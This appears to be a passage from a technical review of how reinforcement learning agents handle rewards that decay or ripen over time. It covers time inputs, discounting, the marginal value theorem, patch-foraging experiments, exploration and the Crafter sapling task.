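The simplest remedy is to make each goal's value visible. If the agent has learned how a goal's value changes, it can also use that value to work out the current step. In the maze, an agent that sees R worth 4 can infer that it is step 4, and therefore that B is worth 4 and A is worth 9.2. This stops working once R reaches its ceiling at step 10, because its value no longer changes.

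*Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022) uses such a cue in a three-dimensional world with two patches. While the agent is in a patch, the reward falls by about 1% per step, and the patch's colour changes in proportion. The designers chose the cue so that agents would not have to count steps or estimate the rate of decay, since animals can often see how much food is left.

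In Animal-AI, a goal's colour shows its current value but not whether that value is rising or falling. A goal halfway between yellow and grey could be doing either, and the agent needs the arrows that Voudouris and colleagues describe to tell which. Neither the colour nor the arrows help while the goal is hidden behind a wall.

A designer can instead add the time to the agent's input. Pardo and colleagues did this with one extra number, the time remaining, scaled to run from −1 to 1. They tested it on 19 simulated control tasks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used model-free method. On many of the tasks, the agents with the extra input scored higher and learned more reliably. In one task, a one-legged robot had to hop as far as possible in a fixed time. With the extra input, it learned to throw itself forwards just before the time ran out.

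Another of their examples resembles waiting for a reward to ripen. The agent can stay in a safe state for no reward or jump into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 immediately and -1 on every step after that. In a ten-step episode, the best plan is to wait for nine steps and jump on the tenth, for a total reward of 1. An agent that cannot tell the steps apart does best by never jumping. A Monte Carlo method doesn't solve this problem, because the agent would still need to act differently in two situations that look identical to it.

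Remaining time and elapsed time are interchangeable only if every episode has the same time limit. When the limit varies, an agent collecting changing rewards may need the elapsed time to judge what a decaying goal is worth and the remaining time to judge whether it can reach it.

Time-blind agents still often do reasonably well. Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the agent may rarely see the same state at different times, or that something else in its observations may change with time. In the maze, the number of goals collected can indicate the time. An agent that never pauses is back at the centre at step 4 with one goal collected, and at step 8 with two. If its state includes which goals it has collected, it can learn the best order without a clock. The number of goals becomes an unreliable guide to the time once the agent pauses or turns round halfway along an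 arm, as agents often do while exploring.

Designers can also make the opposite mistake with time limits. A task in which food regrows forever has no natural end, but designers often cut training into short episodes to give the agent varied experience. If the agent treats each cut as a true ending, it learns to expect no reward afterwards and may neglect food that would regrow a few steps later. Designers can fix this by bootstrapping from the last state when the cut is artificial. With this change, the hopping robot trained in episodes of 200 steps and then hopped for at least a million.

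### Separate values for every step

Another approach is to keep a separate estimate for each state at each time. The update for taking action a at step t then becomes:

Qₜ(s, a) ← Qₜ(s, a) + α[r + γ max Qₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Qₜ(s, a)]

Here Qₜ(s, a) is the estimated return from taking action a in state s at step t, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. Without the time subscripts, this is Q-learning, a standard model-free method. The subscript t + 1 is needed because the agent must value the next state at the time it will get there. If the state lists which goals the agent has collected, the method can learn the best order for collecting the maze's goals, even when the agent sometimes pauses.

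*Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* tested this method on its windy version of the eight-by-three board. The winds change and the rewards follow a fixed rule, but the time-blind agent faces the same difficulty. Each column is safe only at certain points in a six-step cycle. The fastest robot enters column 5 at step 6 and column 6 at step 7, waits there until step 10, crosses column 7 at step 11 and reaches the goal at step 12, three steps later than it could without the winds.

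Ordinary Q-learning failed to improve. It learns one preferred action for each cell, but in column 6 the robot has to wait at some steps and move right at another. No fixed choice of one action per cell can do both, so the failure wasn't due to chance, even though the published learning curves show one run per method. With time-indexed values, the robot found a twelve-step route.

An agent needs more experience to learn separate values for each step. With 24 cells and 200 steps, it has 4,800 combinations of cell and step to learn about, and it can't apply what it learns at step 7 to step 13. Because the winds repeat every six steps, the designer could record only the position in the cycle, which leaves 144 combinations. Rewards that decay once and never recover have no such cycle, but a neural network that takes time as an input can use what it learns at one step to improve its estimates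 for nearby steps.

### Keeping time without a clock

An agent with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can learn to keep time for itself. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) showed an agent two flashes separated by a random interval. To earn a reward, the agent then had to wait for the same length of time before looking at a target. The recurrent agent was almost perfectly accurate, including on intervals it had not seen in training. Its internal activity worked like a counter, rising steadily between the flashes and falling back afterwards.

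An agent without memory also learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately. After the first flash it moved its gaze along a fixed path, so the position of its gaze showed how much time had passed. An agent in a gridworld could similarly time a ripening reward by walking a loop of known length, which an observer might mistake for aimless wandering.

In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent agent to mark every fourth frame of a video. Its internal activity developed a four-step rhythm, and the agent still kept time when the researchers replaced the video with a blank one. The intervals in their experiments were only two to five steps long, so the results provide little evidence about a goal that takes a hundred steps to ripen.

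When a changing goal goes out of view, the agent has to track how long ago it last saw the goal, and also remember what the goal was worth then and which way its value was moving. With several goals, it has to do this for each one. Neither timing experiment tested this combination.

### One life on a seven-cell track

The foraging experiment by Bai and colleagues, described earlier, makes learning about time harder in another way. Neither the agent's position nor the time ever resets, so the agent has to learn from a single unbroken run and can never start again from a known moment.

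The agent has to leave each patch early to reach the other at its peak. Suppose each patch's reward starts at 1 and falls by 20% per step during its ten active steps. Leaving early gives up the last two rewards at one patch, which total about 0.3, but gains the first two at the other, which total 1.8. An agent that considers only the next step will never leave early, because its first step away earns no reward.

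The agent that failed on this track was a standard actor-critic, which learns a policy and a value estimate together. The forward-looking agent did better even without a clock, and may have tracked time roughly using its record of its last twenty actions. The two patches complete a full cycle every twenty steps, so an agent that moves in a regular rhythm could infer its place in the cycle from those actions. But if its rhythm stopped matching the rewards, it could not tell from that record alone.

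The form of the time input matters too. In separate classification experiments, Bai and colleagues found that encoding time as waves worked best for repeating patterns, while encoding it as powers of t worked best for steady trends. Waves suit the alternating patches because the patches repeat, whereas a goal that decays once per episode is closer to a trend.

The group continued this work in *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control* (Bai, Acharyya and colleagues, 2025). On the same track, they compared three standard methods, PPO, soft actor-critic and fitted Q-iteration, each with and without time as an input. Without time as an input, all three settled below the optimum however long they ran. Adding it let them all reach the optimum, but they needed orders of magnitude more experience than the group's own method.

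That method learns to predict the reward at each position and time, then scores every possible path over the next few steps. With three actions and a six-step horizon, there are 729 paths. It also adds an estimate of the reward beyond the horizon. After 200 steps of random movement, it needed about 20 more to reach the optimum.

The size of that advantage is less certain than the benefit of the clock. As published, the formulas for fitted Q-iteration and PPO use the next position's value at the current time instead of at the next time step. If the code does the same, both methods are at a disadvantage. Soft actor-critic uses the correct time and was still far slower, so this error can't fully explain the gap. The track is also an easy case for a method that scores every path, because nothing on it is random, the rewards repeat exactly, and there are only a few paths to compare.

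### When the discount factor changes the best order

Even with perfect value estimates, discounting may lead an agent to choose an order that earns a lower total. In the maze, the rewards at steps 6 and 10 have weights of γ⁴ and γ⁸ relative to the reward at step 2, so the two leading orders are worth:

B, A, R: 6 + 8.8γ⁴ + 10γ⁸

A, B, R: 9.6 + 2γ⁴ + 10γ⁸

The order B, A, R is better when 6.8γ⁴ is greater than 3.6, which requires γ to be above about 0.853. When γ is below about 0.795, a third order is best.

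| Discount factor | Best order | Total without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.795 | A, R, B | 15.6 |
| 0.795 to 0.853 | A, B, R | 21.6 |
| Above 0.853 | B, A, R | 24.8 |

The simple greedy agent follows the order A, B, R, and the time-blind agent learns A, R, B from its averages. An observer who sees an agent earn 15.6 therefore can't tell whether it is time-blind or correctly maximising a heavily discounted return. Retraining the agent with a clock would help separate the two explanations. An agent that was only time-blind should switch to a better order, while an agent with a discount factor of 0.75 should continue with A, R, B.

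The threshold also depends on how finely the designer divides time into steps. Suppose each arm of the maze is 20 steps long instead of 2, and the goals change value a tenth as fast. The agent chooses between the same values as before, but B, A, R is now best only if γ is above about 0.984. Even with a discount factor of 0.98, the agent should visit A first.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) studies this kind of threshold in general and calls it the Blackwell discount factor. Above it, every policy that is best for the discounted return is also best in the long run. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the threshold is always below 1 when episodes have a fixed maximum length and there are finitely many policies, so maximizing the discounted return with a high enough discount factor also maximizes the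 undiscounted total.

*Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) seems to show the opposite for environments with loops. In its example, an agent can lose 1 to leave a loop or keep going round it, losing 1 on one step and gaining γ, the discount factor, on the next. Each circuit loses a little, so the total falls without limit if the agent never leaves, but going round forever gives the better discounted return for every γ below 1. This holds because the reward inside the loop rises with γ. If that reward is fixed at 0.9, leaving is better at a discount factor of 0.99. The example is still relevant to regrowing rewards, where an agent can keep circling between sites whose rewards barely make up for the walk.

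Yin and colleagues note that values of γ close to 1 make learning slower and less stable. The effect is worse for an agent that can't observe the time, because a lower γ shrinks the conflicts between rewards at different times. When Pardo and colleagues set γ to 1, their PPO agents that didn't know the remaining time often failed drastically, and the advantage of the agents that knew it became even clearer.

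## When should an agent leave a shrinking reward or wait for a growing one?

Discounting can change which goal an agent should visit first and how long it should stay there. In a patch, where the reward falls on every step, the agent has to decide when to leave the remaining reward. Beside a ripening goal, it has to decide how long to let the value rise. In both cases, it should compare what one more step there would add with what the same step could earn elsewhere.

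### The marginal value theorem

The patch described earlier gives 10 on the first step and 80% of the previous reward on each later step. If a fresh patch of the same kind is always three steps away and the agent earns nothing while it walks, the agent should choose the length of stay that gives the highest average reward per step over the stay and the walk combined.

| Steps in the patch | Reward collected | Average per step, walk included |
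|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 18 | 3.60 |
| 3 | 24.4 | 4.07 |
| 4 | 29.5 | **4.22** |
| 5 | 33.6 | 4.20 |
| 6 | 36.9 | 4.10 |

The agent does best to stay four steps, because a fifth would bring 4.10, less than the 4.22 per step it averages by leaving after four. This is an instance of Charnov's marginal value theorem, under which an agent should leave a patch when the patch's current rate falls to the best long-run average the agent can earn. Charnov called this threshold the "average capture rate for the habitat" (quoted in Dunning 1988, *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models*).

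The average reward per step has to include the steps spent walking between patches. An agent that left as soon as a fresh patch offered more than the current one would leave after one step and average only 2.5. If the walk took ten steps instead of three, the best stay would be seven steps.

For a smoothly falling reward, calculus gives the same rule. Suppose the patch pays at a rate of Ne^(−kn) after n steps, where N is the starting rate and k sets how fast it falls. The agent has then collected (N/k)(1 − e^(−kn)). With a travel time of T steps, its average over the cycle is

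A(n) = N(1 − e^(−kn)) / [k(n + T)]

This average is highest where its derivative is zero, which happens when Ne^(−kn) = A(n). The left side is the patch's current rate, so this is the theorem again. Rearranging gives

e^(kn) = 1 + k(n + T)

The best length of stay does not depend on N, so doubling every reward would not change it. If k is 0.01 and travel takes 58 steps, the agent should leave at about step 91, when the patch's reward rate has fallen to about 40% of its starting value.

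*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* sets out Charnov's general version, which allows several types of patch and subtracts the energy spent on searching and travelling. Setting the derivative to zero for each type gives the same threshold for all of them, so the agent leaves every patch at the same net rate. The agent stays longer in a rich patch because the patch's rate takes longer to fall to the threshold.

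The best time to leave depends on the average, which itself depends on when the agent leaves. The agent can find both by updating each in turn. If it leaves the first patch above after one step, it averages 2.5, so it should stay while the next reward is above 2.5, which is seven steps. Staying seven steps raises its average to 3.95, so it should stay five steps instead. That raises the average to 4.20, so it should stay four, and further updates don't change the length of the stay. At every stage before the last, the agent's average was too low, so following the rule would make it stay too long.

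The theorem also assumes a long run of visits, and Dunning notes that some models of patch choice depend on the forager visiting several patches in one outing. The rule fails near the end of an episode. An agent with three steps left should not start a three-step walk, however poor its current patch has become.

### Twelve agents in a 32-metre arena

Wispinski and colleagues compared trained agents' behaviour with the theorem's predictions in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, the study with colour-changing patches mentioned earlier. Their arena was a flat, 32-metre square with two half-sphere patches, each 4 metres across. An episode lasted 3,600 steps. The reward in a patch decayed with k = 0.01, and a patch refilled only when the agent entered the other one, so an agent gained nothing by stepping out and back in.

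The agents were model-free and had a recurrent network for memory. They sensed the arena through beams that detected the type, distance and colour of whatever they hit. The team trained twelve agents, three with each of four discount factors, for about 120 million steps each. The distance setting for the patches varied between 5 and 12 metres across training episodes. The team tested every agent for 50 episodes at each distance of 6, 8, 10 and 12 metres.

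On average, the agents left a patch at step 121.7 and took 57.7 steps to reach the other one. They stayed about 9.6 steps longer for each extra metre between the patches. The theorem predicts a change in this direction, because a longer walk lowers the average reward the agent can earn. The result also rules out the possibility that the agents had simply learned to leave whenever the patch faded to a particular shade, since that rule would have produced the same stay at every distance.

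Wispinski and colleagues found that the agents stayed an average of 15.8 steps longer than the theorem predicts. Subtracting this from the mean leaving step puts the prediction at about step 106, but the formula above gives step 91 for a walk of the same length. The two differ because the team calculated its prediction from each agent's own average reward. An agent that wanders or leaves at the wrong time earns less than the best possible average, and a fading patch takes longer to fall to that lower level. The team's prediction can therefore be too late but never too early, so it understates how long the agents overstayed. Compared with step 91, they stayed about 31 steps too long.

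With a 58-step walk, the mistake of leaving at step 122 instead of step 91 lowers the average reward by only about 2%. Training therefore gave the agents little incentive to find the exact step, and it would have been hard to tell from the score alone that they missed it.

Some of the overstaying was correct for the agents' task, which was to maximise a discounted return. Leaving means giving up a small reward now for larger ones after a walk, and discounting favours staying because it shrinks those later rewards. For a 58-step walk, the best step at which to leave is 91 without discounting, about 94 with a discount factor of 0.999, and about 118 with a discount factor of 0.99.

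To allow for this, the team simulated staying one more step and leaving at once, each followed by 5,000 steps of regular foraging. They then found the length of stay at which the two choices were worth the same. Compared with this discounted benchmark, the agents overstayed by only 0.9 steps, which was not significantly different from zero. Agents with higher discount factors also followed the undiscounted theorem more closely, as expected if discounting explains the overstaying.

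But errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the average of 0.9. The agents stayed too long at 6 and 8 metres and left too early at 12 metres, having learned to adjust to distance but not by enough.

### Rising activity before leaving

People and animals also tend to overstay in computerised foraging tasks, so Wispinski and colleagues compared the agents' internal activity with recordings from monkeys in an earlier experiment. Neurons in the monkeys' cingulate cortex had become steadily more active before the animals left a patch. One theory is that this activity tracks accumulating evidence for leaving, and the animal leaves when the activity reaches a threshold. The animal would then leave later if the activity rose more slowly or the threshold were higher.

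The team examined one agent in detail and found similar results in several others. At a given distance, the activity of some memory units rose faster during visits that ended early. In the example unit, this relationship held for 19 consecutive steps but was weak, with a correlation of about −0.12 at step 20. The reward faded identically on every visit, so the fading alone can't explain why some ended sooner.

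When the patches were farther apart, the agent's activity rose more between entering and leaving a patch, but the steepness of the rise did not change significantly. In the monkeys, both the size and the steepness of the rise changed, so the match is only partial. Wispinski and colleagues caution that neither the agents nor the animals necessarily decide by accumulating evidence, since other mechanisms could produce a similar rise.

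### Learning an average reward

Discounting keeps the return finite in a task without an end, but in a patch it also makes the agent stay longer. Average-reward learning avoids this by subtracting the average reward from every step. In its basic form, known as R-learning, the update becomes

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r − ρ + V(s′) − V(s)]

where ρ is the agent's running estimate of its average reward per step. There is no discount factor. V(s) now predicts how much more than the average the agent will collect from state s onwards.

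In the small patch above, the average reward ρ settles at 4.22 if the agent learns the best policy. The fourth step is worth taking because it brings 5.12, which is 0.90 above the average. The fifth is not, because it would bring 4.10, which is 0.12 below the average. The agent in effect learns to follow the marginal value theorem. Learning an average reward suits patches and regrowing food, which can keep providing reward indefinitely. It is less natural in an episode with three goals that the agent can collect once each, because there is no long-run average to learn.

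In *R-learning in actor-critic model…*, Shuvaev, Starosta and colleagues (2020) studied a version in which recent rewards count more towards the average. They gave thirsty mice two water ports. Each drop was 80% the size of the one before, and switching to the other port restored the full size. Mice left a port at a larger drop size when the first drop was always 18 microlitres than when it was always 12. Both a discounted agent and an average-reward agent reproduced this pattern.

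A second experiment distinguished the discounted agent from the average-reward agent. The first drop was now 6, 12 or 18 microlitres at random, so the long-run average reward was the same throughout. The theorem then predicts a single leaving threshold, which the discounted agent had. The mice and the average-reward agent left at a higher threshold after a large first drop. A large drop raises the recent average reward, and in the mice this average appeared to fall more slowly than the drops shrank.

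Shuvaev and colleagues call this rule the "Leaky MVT". It fitted the choices of seven mice better than the original theorem, even after a penalty for extra parameters. The group's recordings of dopamine neurons did not help to decide between the two kinds of learning, because the neurons' activity correlated almost equally with the learning signals of the discounted agent (0.52) and the average-reward agent (0.51).

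The leaky rule is a second possible explanation for overstaying. While an animal stays in a fading patch, its recent average falls along with the reward, so the reward takes longer to drop to the average than it would if the average stayed fixed. Replacing discounting with a short-memory average may therefore just replace one cause of overstaying with another. A longer memory brings the rule closer to the theorem but makes the agent slower to adapt when the environment changes. Wispinski and colleagues suggest average-reward learning as a next step, though all twelve of their agents used discounting.

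### How long to wait

Suppose an agent stands beside a ripening reward and could also collect something elsewhere. Let R(t) be the value of the ripening reward at step t, and F(t) the most the agent can still collect elsewhere if it takes the reward at that step. Let c be the penalty that an extra step adds. Without discounting, waiting for one more step beats collecting now when

R(t + 1) − R(t) > c + F(t) − F(t + 1)

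The left side is the next step's growth. The right side is the time penalty plus whatever the delay loses elsewhere.

For example, suppose an agent is at a ripening reward that is worth 4 now and gains 1 per step up to a ceiling of 10. A decaying reward four steps away is worth 12 now and loses 0.5 per step. Each step also carries a penalty of 0.1 until the agent has collected both. Waiting a step therefore gains 1 and loses 0.6, so an agent that collects the ripening reward first should wait until it reaches its ceiling. Collecting it at once and then walking to the decaying reward earns 4 + 10 − 0.4 = 13.6, while waiting six steps first earns 10 + 7 − 1 = 16.

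The agent does even better if it fetches the decaying reward first and then comes back. The ripening reward grows while the agent is away, so the total is 10 + 10 − 0.8 = 19.2. The rule correctly compares waiting with collecting now, but it omits the option of leaving and returning. Similarly, in the three-goal maze, goal R reaches its ceiling while the agent collects B and A, so the agent never has to wait.

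With a discount factor of γ, each step of waiting also shrinks the weight of the reward. Consider a single reward, currently worth R, that gains g per step, with no penalty for waiting and nothing else to collect. Waiting another step increases the discounted return when γ(R + g) > R, or equivalently when R is below γg/(1 − γ). For a goal that ripens from 0 to 1 over 100 steps, g is 0.01. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 should wait until the goal is worth 0.99, but an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 should collect it at 0.09. An observer might think the second agent had never learned to wait, even though it would be maximising its discounted return.

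Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, show that biology, economics and machine learning share a version of this rule: wait while the reward's percentage growth rate exceeds the discount rate. If a reward grows steadily from zero, its percentage growth rate at time t is 1/t, so with a discount rate of 0.05 the best time to collect is t = 20. The agent should therefore wait if the choice is between collecting at 15 and at 20, but not if it is between 20 and 25, although the delay is the same and its preferences have not changed. A reward that grows by a fixed percentage has no such turning point, so the agent should either collect it immediately or wait for as long as the growth lasts.

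The risk of losing a reward has the same effect as discounting. Suppose a ripening reward gains 1 per step but has a 5% chance of vanishing before the next step. At a value of 10, waiting one more step is worth 0.95 × 11 = 10.45 on average, so the agent should wait. At 20, waiting is worth 19.95, so the agent should collect the reward.

Checking only one step ahead can fail when growth starts late. While a growing goal in Animal-AI is still in its initial delay, waiting one more step adds nothing, so an agent following the one-step rule collects immediately, even if the goal is about to multiply in value. The agent then has to compare collecting now with collecting at each later step. The one-step rule is safe when growth only slows down and what the agent loses by waiting another step never decreases, because once waiting stops being worthwhile, it won't become worthwhile again.

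### Delayed gratification in animals and agents

Delayed gratification means giving up a smaller reward now for a larger one later. In Walter Mischel's experiments, four-year-olds could have a second marshmallow if they left the first one uneaten while the experimenter was out of the room. Some found it hard to wait. The reward stays at one marshmallow until the experimenter returns and then doubles, rather than growing gradually, so a child who looked only a moment ahead would see no reason to wait.

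Tannira and Bettencourt note that pigeons, rats and monkeys also tend to take small immediate rewards, even when waiting would get them more food overall. The risk of dying before the food arrives is much too small to explain this, since it would justify discount rates 10 to 100 times lower than those researchers observe. They argue that experiments often fail to separate two causes, because an animal that expects a reward to grow slowly behaves just like one that discounts the future heavily. The two causes are easier to separate in artificial agents, because designers know the discount factor and can set how fast the rewards grow.

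Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, tested an advantage actor-critic (A2C) agent, a common model-free type, on a game called Flower. Seeds worth nothing grow into flowers worth up to 10 points. After the agent collects one, another starts to grow as soon as the agent moves away. The best plan is to collect each flower when it matures.

The agent's score rose at first as it learned where the flowers were. Then it found a circuit through all of them, and as it completed the circuit faster, its score fell because the flowers no longer had time to grow. If flowers gained value at a steady rate from the start, faster rounds would bring smaller rewards more often and the total would stay the same. So the flowers presumably gained value more slowly at first, as with a goal whose growth starts late.

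The trained agent averaged 229 points. Bontrager and colleagues also ran six planning programs, which could simulate the game's future but had only 40 milliseconds to choose each move. The best scored 605, four others scored between 299 and 393, and a greedy search scored 7. These scores are weak evidence that the planners accounted for the value of waiting. Bontrager and colleagues suspect that some of them just collected flowers more slowly, like the untrained agent.

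In a second game, Invest, the agent could hand over points and get more back later. One banker turned 3 points into 5 after 30 time steps, another turned 7 into 15 after 60, and a third turned 5 into 10 after 90. The second banker gave the most profit per step, about 0.13 points, compared with 0.07 for the first and 0.06 for the third. The best plan was to invest with all three as often as possible, but the trained agent used only the quickest banker. After each investment it ran to a far corner and waited there until the payment arrived, which delayed its next investment. The run took about as long as the payment took to arrive, so the agent seems to have learned to associate the corner with the reward.

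That agent waited for no good reason, but in some tasks waiting does not reduce reward at all. *Let it Cook* (2026) trains agents to wait as much as they can without losing task reward. In the video game Pong and in CartPole, a pole-balancing task, it adds a learned waiting policy to an agent that already has a perfect score. The combined agents kept that score while spending well over half of their time steps committed to waiting.

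## How does an agent discover that hurrying or waiting pays?

An agent can apply the rules for leaving and waiting once it knows how each reward changes. A learning agent has to find this out from the rewards it collects, and early in training it collects them at nearly random times. It tends to reach fast-decaying goals too late and slow-ripening goals too early, so it learns low values for both and has little reason to try them again at a better time.

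### What a wandering beginner collects

Suppose a ripening goal gains value steadily from 0 to 1 over 40 steps, and an agent moving at random has a 0.1 chance of touching it on each step. The agent receives the full value only if it misses the goal 40 times in a row, which has a probability of 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. In all other episodes it receives less, which pulls down its estimate of what the ripe goal is worth. On average it collects about a quarter of the full value.

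The opposite error occurs with goal B, which is worthless from step 8 onward in the three-goal maze. An agent that walks straight there collects 6. An agent that moves to a random neighbouring cell on every step takes 20 steps on average to reach B. It gets nothing from B in about two thirds of episodes, and its average reward is about 1.5.

The same random walk collects about 7.8 of a possible 10 from goal R, because R ripens in only 10 steps and has usually ripened by the time the walker arrives. The bias therefore depends on how fast a goal changes compared with how long the agent takes to reach it by chance.

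Practice corrects the error for decaying goals more easily than the error for ripening ones. As the agent gets better at finding its way, it reaches decaying goals sooner and gets more for them, so its estimates rise. With a ripening goal, better navigation can reduce the reward. If the agent learns to walk straight to the 40-step goal and arrives at step 5, it collects 0.125, about half of what it got by wandering, and it never sees the goal ripe. The Flower agent described earlier lost points in a similar way when its circuit got faster.

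Collecting a goal also keeps the agent from learning what waiting would have brought. If it takes the goal at step 5, it learns the goal's value at that step, but not what the value would have been at step 6 or step 40. The early reward may look like a success, and language models acting as agents can also settle on the first reward they find.

### Short pauses and long ones

In ε-greedy exploration, a common method, the agent follows its current estimates on most steps and takes a random action on the rest, perhaps 10%. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) notes that such simple methods are not enough when rewards are sparse or deceptive. A ripening goal can be deceptive because a small reward now draws the agent away from a larger one later.

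How badly the method fails depends on how the goal's value grows. If the value rises on every step and the agent can see how ripe the goal is, one random pause can reveal that the goal is worth slightly more a step later. The agent can then learn to pause once, then twice, and eventually for the full wait over many episodes. This doesn't work if growth starts late. If the value stays the same for the first 30 steps, an agent that currently prefers to collect the goal would have to take 30 random actions in a row to see it grow. If the agent acts randomly 10% of the time, the chance of that is 10⁻³⁰.

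Committed exploration, in which the agent repeats each random action for several steps, makes long waits much more likely. Voudouris and colleagues use a random agent of this kind as a baseline in Animal-AI, where it holds each action for about five steps. Three of the nine actions (doing nothing, turning left and turning right) keep the agent roughly where it is. If it picked a new action on every step, its chance of staying put for 30 steps would be 1 in 3³⁰, or about 1 in 200 trillion. Holding each action for five steps raises the chance to 1 in 3⁶, or 1 in 729.

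That baseline doesn't learn, but a learning agent could explore in the same way. The designer would have to choose how long the commitments last, and five steps would still be too short for a goal that takes several hundred steps to ripen. Drawing the length from a wide range would help, but the agent would then spend some long stretches pushing against a fence or standing still while other goals decay.

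### Learning to press a button

Designers can also make the rewarding behaviour easier to find with a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that starts with simpler versions. Voudouris and colleagues tested one in an Animal-AI version of the operant chamber, the box in which a laboratory animal learns to press a lever for food. The agent has to press a button to make a green goal appear nearby, then collect the goal. Walls surround the button on three sides, so the agent has to approach it from the front.

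The curriculum had five stages. In the first, the agent started directly in front of the button, where it was likely to press it by accident. It started farther back in the next two stages and at a random point along a line across the arena in the fourth. In the last, it could start anywhere. Each stage lasted 400,000 steps and mixed in the earlier ones. The team trained PPO and Dreamer-v3, a model-based agent that practises on sequences its learned model generates, both with and without the curriculum. All the agents trained for two million steps and then played 100 test episodes of the full task.

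PPO did not learn to press the button without the curriculum. It solved some configurations with the curriculum, but the two PPO agents did not differ significantly from each other or from the random agent. Dreamer-v3 learned the task both ways and did significantly better with the curriculum (p = 0.036 after correction for multiple comparisons). PPO can collect goals, since it scored well above chance after one million steps in a simpler task where goals fell from a tree in the middle of the arena.

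The team appears to have trained only one agent for each combination of method and curriculum. The significance tests therefore compare test episodes from particular agents, and another training run could give a different result. The experiment also can't show that Dreamer-v3 did better because it has a model, since the two methods differ in many other ways, including network size.

This curriculum varied the distance to the button, and nothing in the task changed value with time. A similar curriculum for waiting could begin with goals that ripen in five steps and gradually increase the ripening time. That time would have to vary within each stage, or the agent might learn to wait for a fixed number of steps instead of checking whether the goal is ripe.

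### The sapling in Crafter

Researchers have long recorded agents failing to discover one ripening reward in Crafter, a survival game on a 64-by-64 grid. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced the game as a simplified, two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools, finds food and fights monsters. It gets a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each of 22 achievements in an episode. It also loses 0.1 for each health point lost and gains 0.1 for each point recovered.

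One achievement in Crafter is to eat a plant. The agent has to collect a sapling from grass, plant it, protect it from monsters, and eat it once it is ripe. *CrafterDojo* (Park, Cho and Ahn, 2025) gives the ripening time as 300 steps. In Craftax, the larger and faster successor by Matthews and colleagues, it is 600 steps, according to *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026).

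Trying to eat a plant too early in Crafter seems to do less harm than touching a goal too early in Animal-AI, which removes the goal. *One Life to Learn* (2025), which tests whether programs can work out Crafter's rules, includes a scenario where the agent tries to eat an unripe plant, apparently as an action that should fail. But the agent gets no partial reward for a half-grown plant, so it learns nothing from waiting too briefly.

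Finding a sapling in Crafter is easy. *Thinking with Patterns* (2026) drops the plant achievements from its version of the game because the player always starts on grass and can complete them by repeating actions in one place. But that version has no monsters, whereas in the full game the agent also has to keep itself and the sapling alive.

The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each player planted a sapling and ate a ripe plant. The results for human experts and for agents trained for one million steps are from Hafner's original work. The results at ten million steps are from *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), which introduced the EMERALD agent.

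| Player | Training steps | Planted a sapling | Ate a ripe plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | 44.6% | 0.0% |
| Rainbow (model-free) | 1 million | 94.2% | 0.0% |
| PPO (model-free) | 1 million | 65.0% | 0.0% |
| DreamerV2 (model-based) | 1 million | 84.4% | 0.1% |
| DreamerV3, larger version (model-based) | 10 million | 97.0% | 0.8% |
| Δ-IRIS (model-based) | 10 million | 96.9% | 0.0% |
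| EMERALD (model-based) | 10 million | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Human experts | Several hours of practice | 24% | 8% |

The agents plant saplings so often because planting is itself an achievement and earns a reward of 1 immediately. Human experts planted far less often, but they ate a plant in a third of the episodes in which they had planted one, compared with about one in a thousand for EMERALD.

EMERALD was the first agent to beat the human experts' overall Crafter score, with 58.1 against 50.5. It made an iron pickaxe in 41.5% of episodes, compared with 26% for the humans. An iron pickaxe requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron, so the agent's failure to eat plants was not due to difficulty with long preparation. Each stage of making the pickaxe earns its own reward, whereas a growing sapling brings none for hundreds of steps.

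Heavy discounting doesn't explain the failure either. With EMERALD's discount factor of 0.997, a reward 300 steps away keeps about 41% of its weight. A more likely cause is that EMERALD learns its behaviour from imagined sequences only 15 steps long. A newly planted sapling can't ripen within one, so the agent has to rely on its value estimate for what happens later. To learn that a sapling is worth guarding, it has to eat ripe plants, which it almost never does.

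### Bonuses for novelty

Another way to get that experience is to reward the agent for seeing something new. Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to copy the outputs of a second, fixed network with random weights. The first network makes larger errors on unfamiliar observations, and the agent receives the error as a bonus. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) bases its bonus on how badly a learned model predicts what happens next. E3B rewards the agent for reaching situations unlike those it has already seen in the same episode.

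A novelty bonus could encourage waiting if the agent can see the goal change. A ripening goal in Animal-AI changes visibly, so watching it brings new observations. In Craftax, a sapling looks the same until it is ripe, because the game has only two kinds of plant block, unripe and ripe. Until then, the bonus gives the agent more reason to explore elsewhere than to stay and guard the sapling.

Hafner trained an RND agent and a model-based curiosity agent, Plan2Explore, without any reward from the game. Both ate a plant in 0.0% of episodes. RND planted saplings in 21.4% of episodes and Plan2Explore in 14.0%, both less often than an agent acting at random.

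In the full version of Craftax, Matthews and colleagues added novelty bonuses to the game's own reward and trained each agent for one billion steps. PPO with memory ignored the plant. Of the methods they tried, E3B ate it most often, but earned significantly less reward overall. Its success with the plant may have had little to do with learning to wait. PPO with memory went into the dungeons more than the other agents, for larger rewards, so E3B may have spent more time on the surface, where it could find its saplings again.

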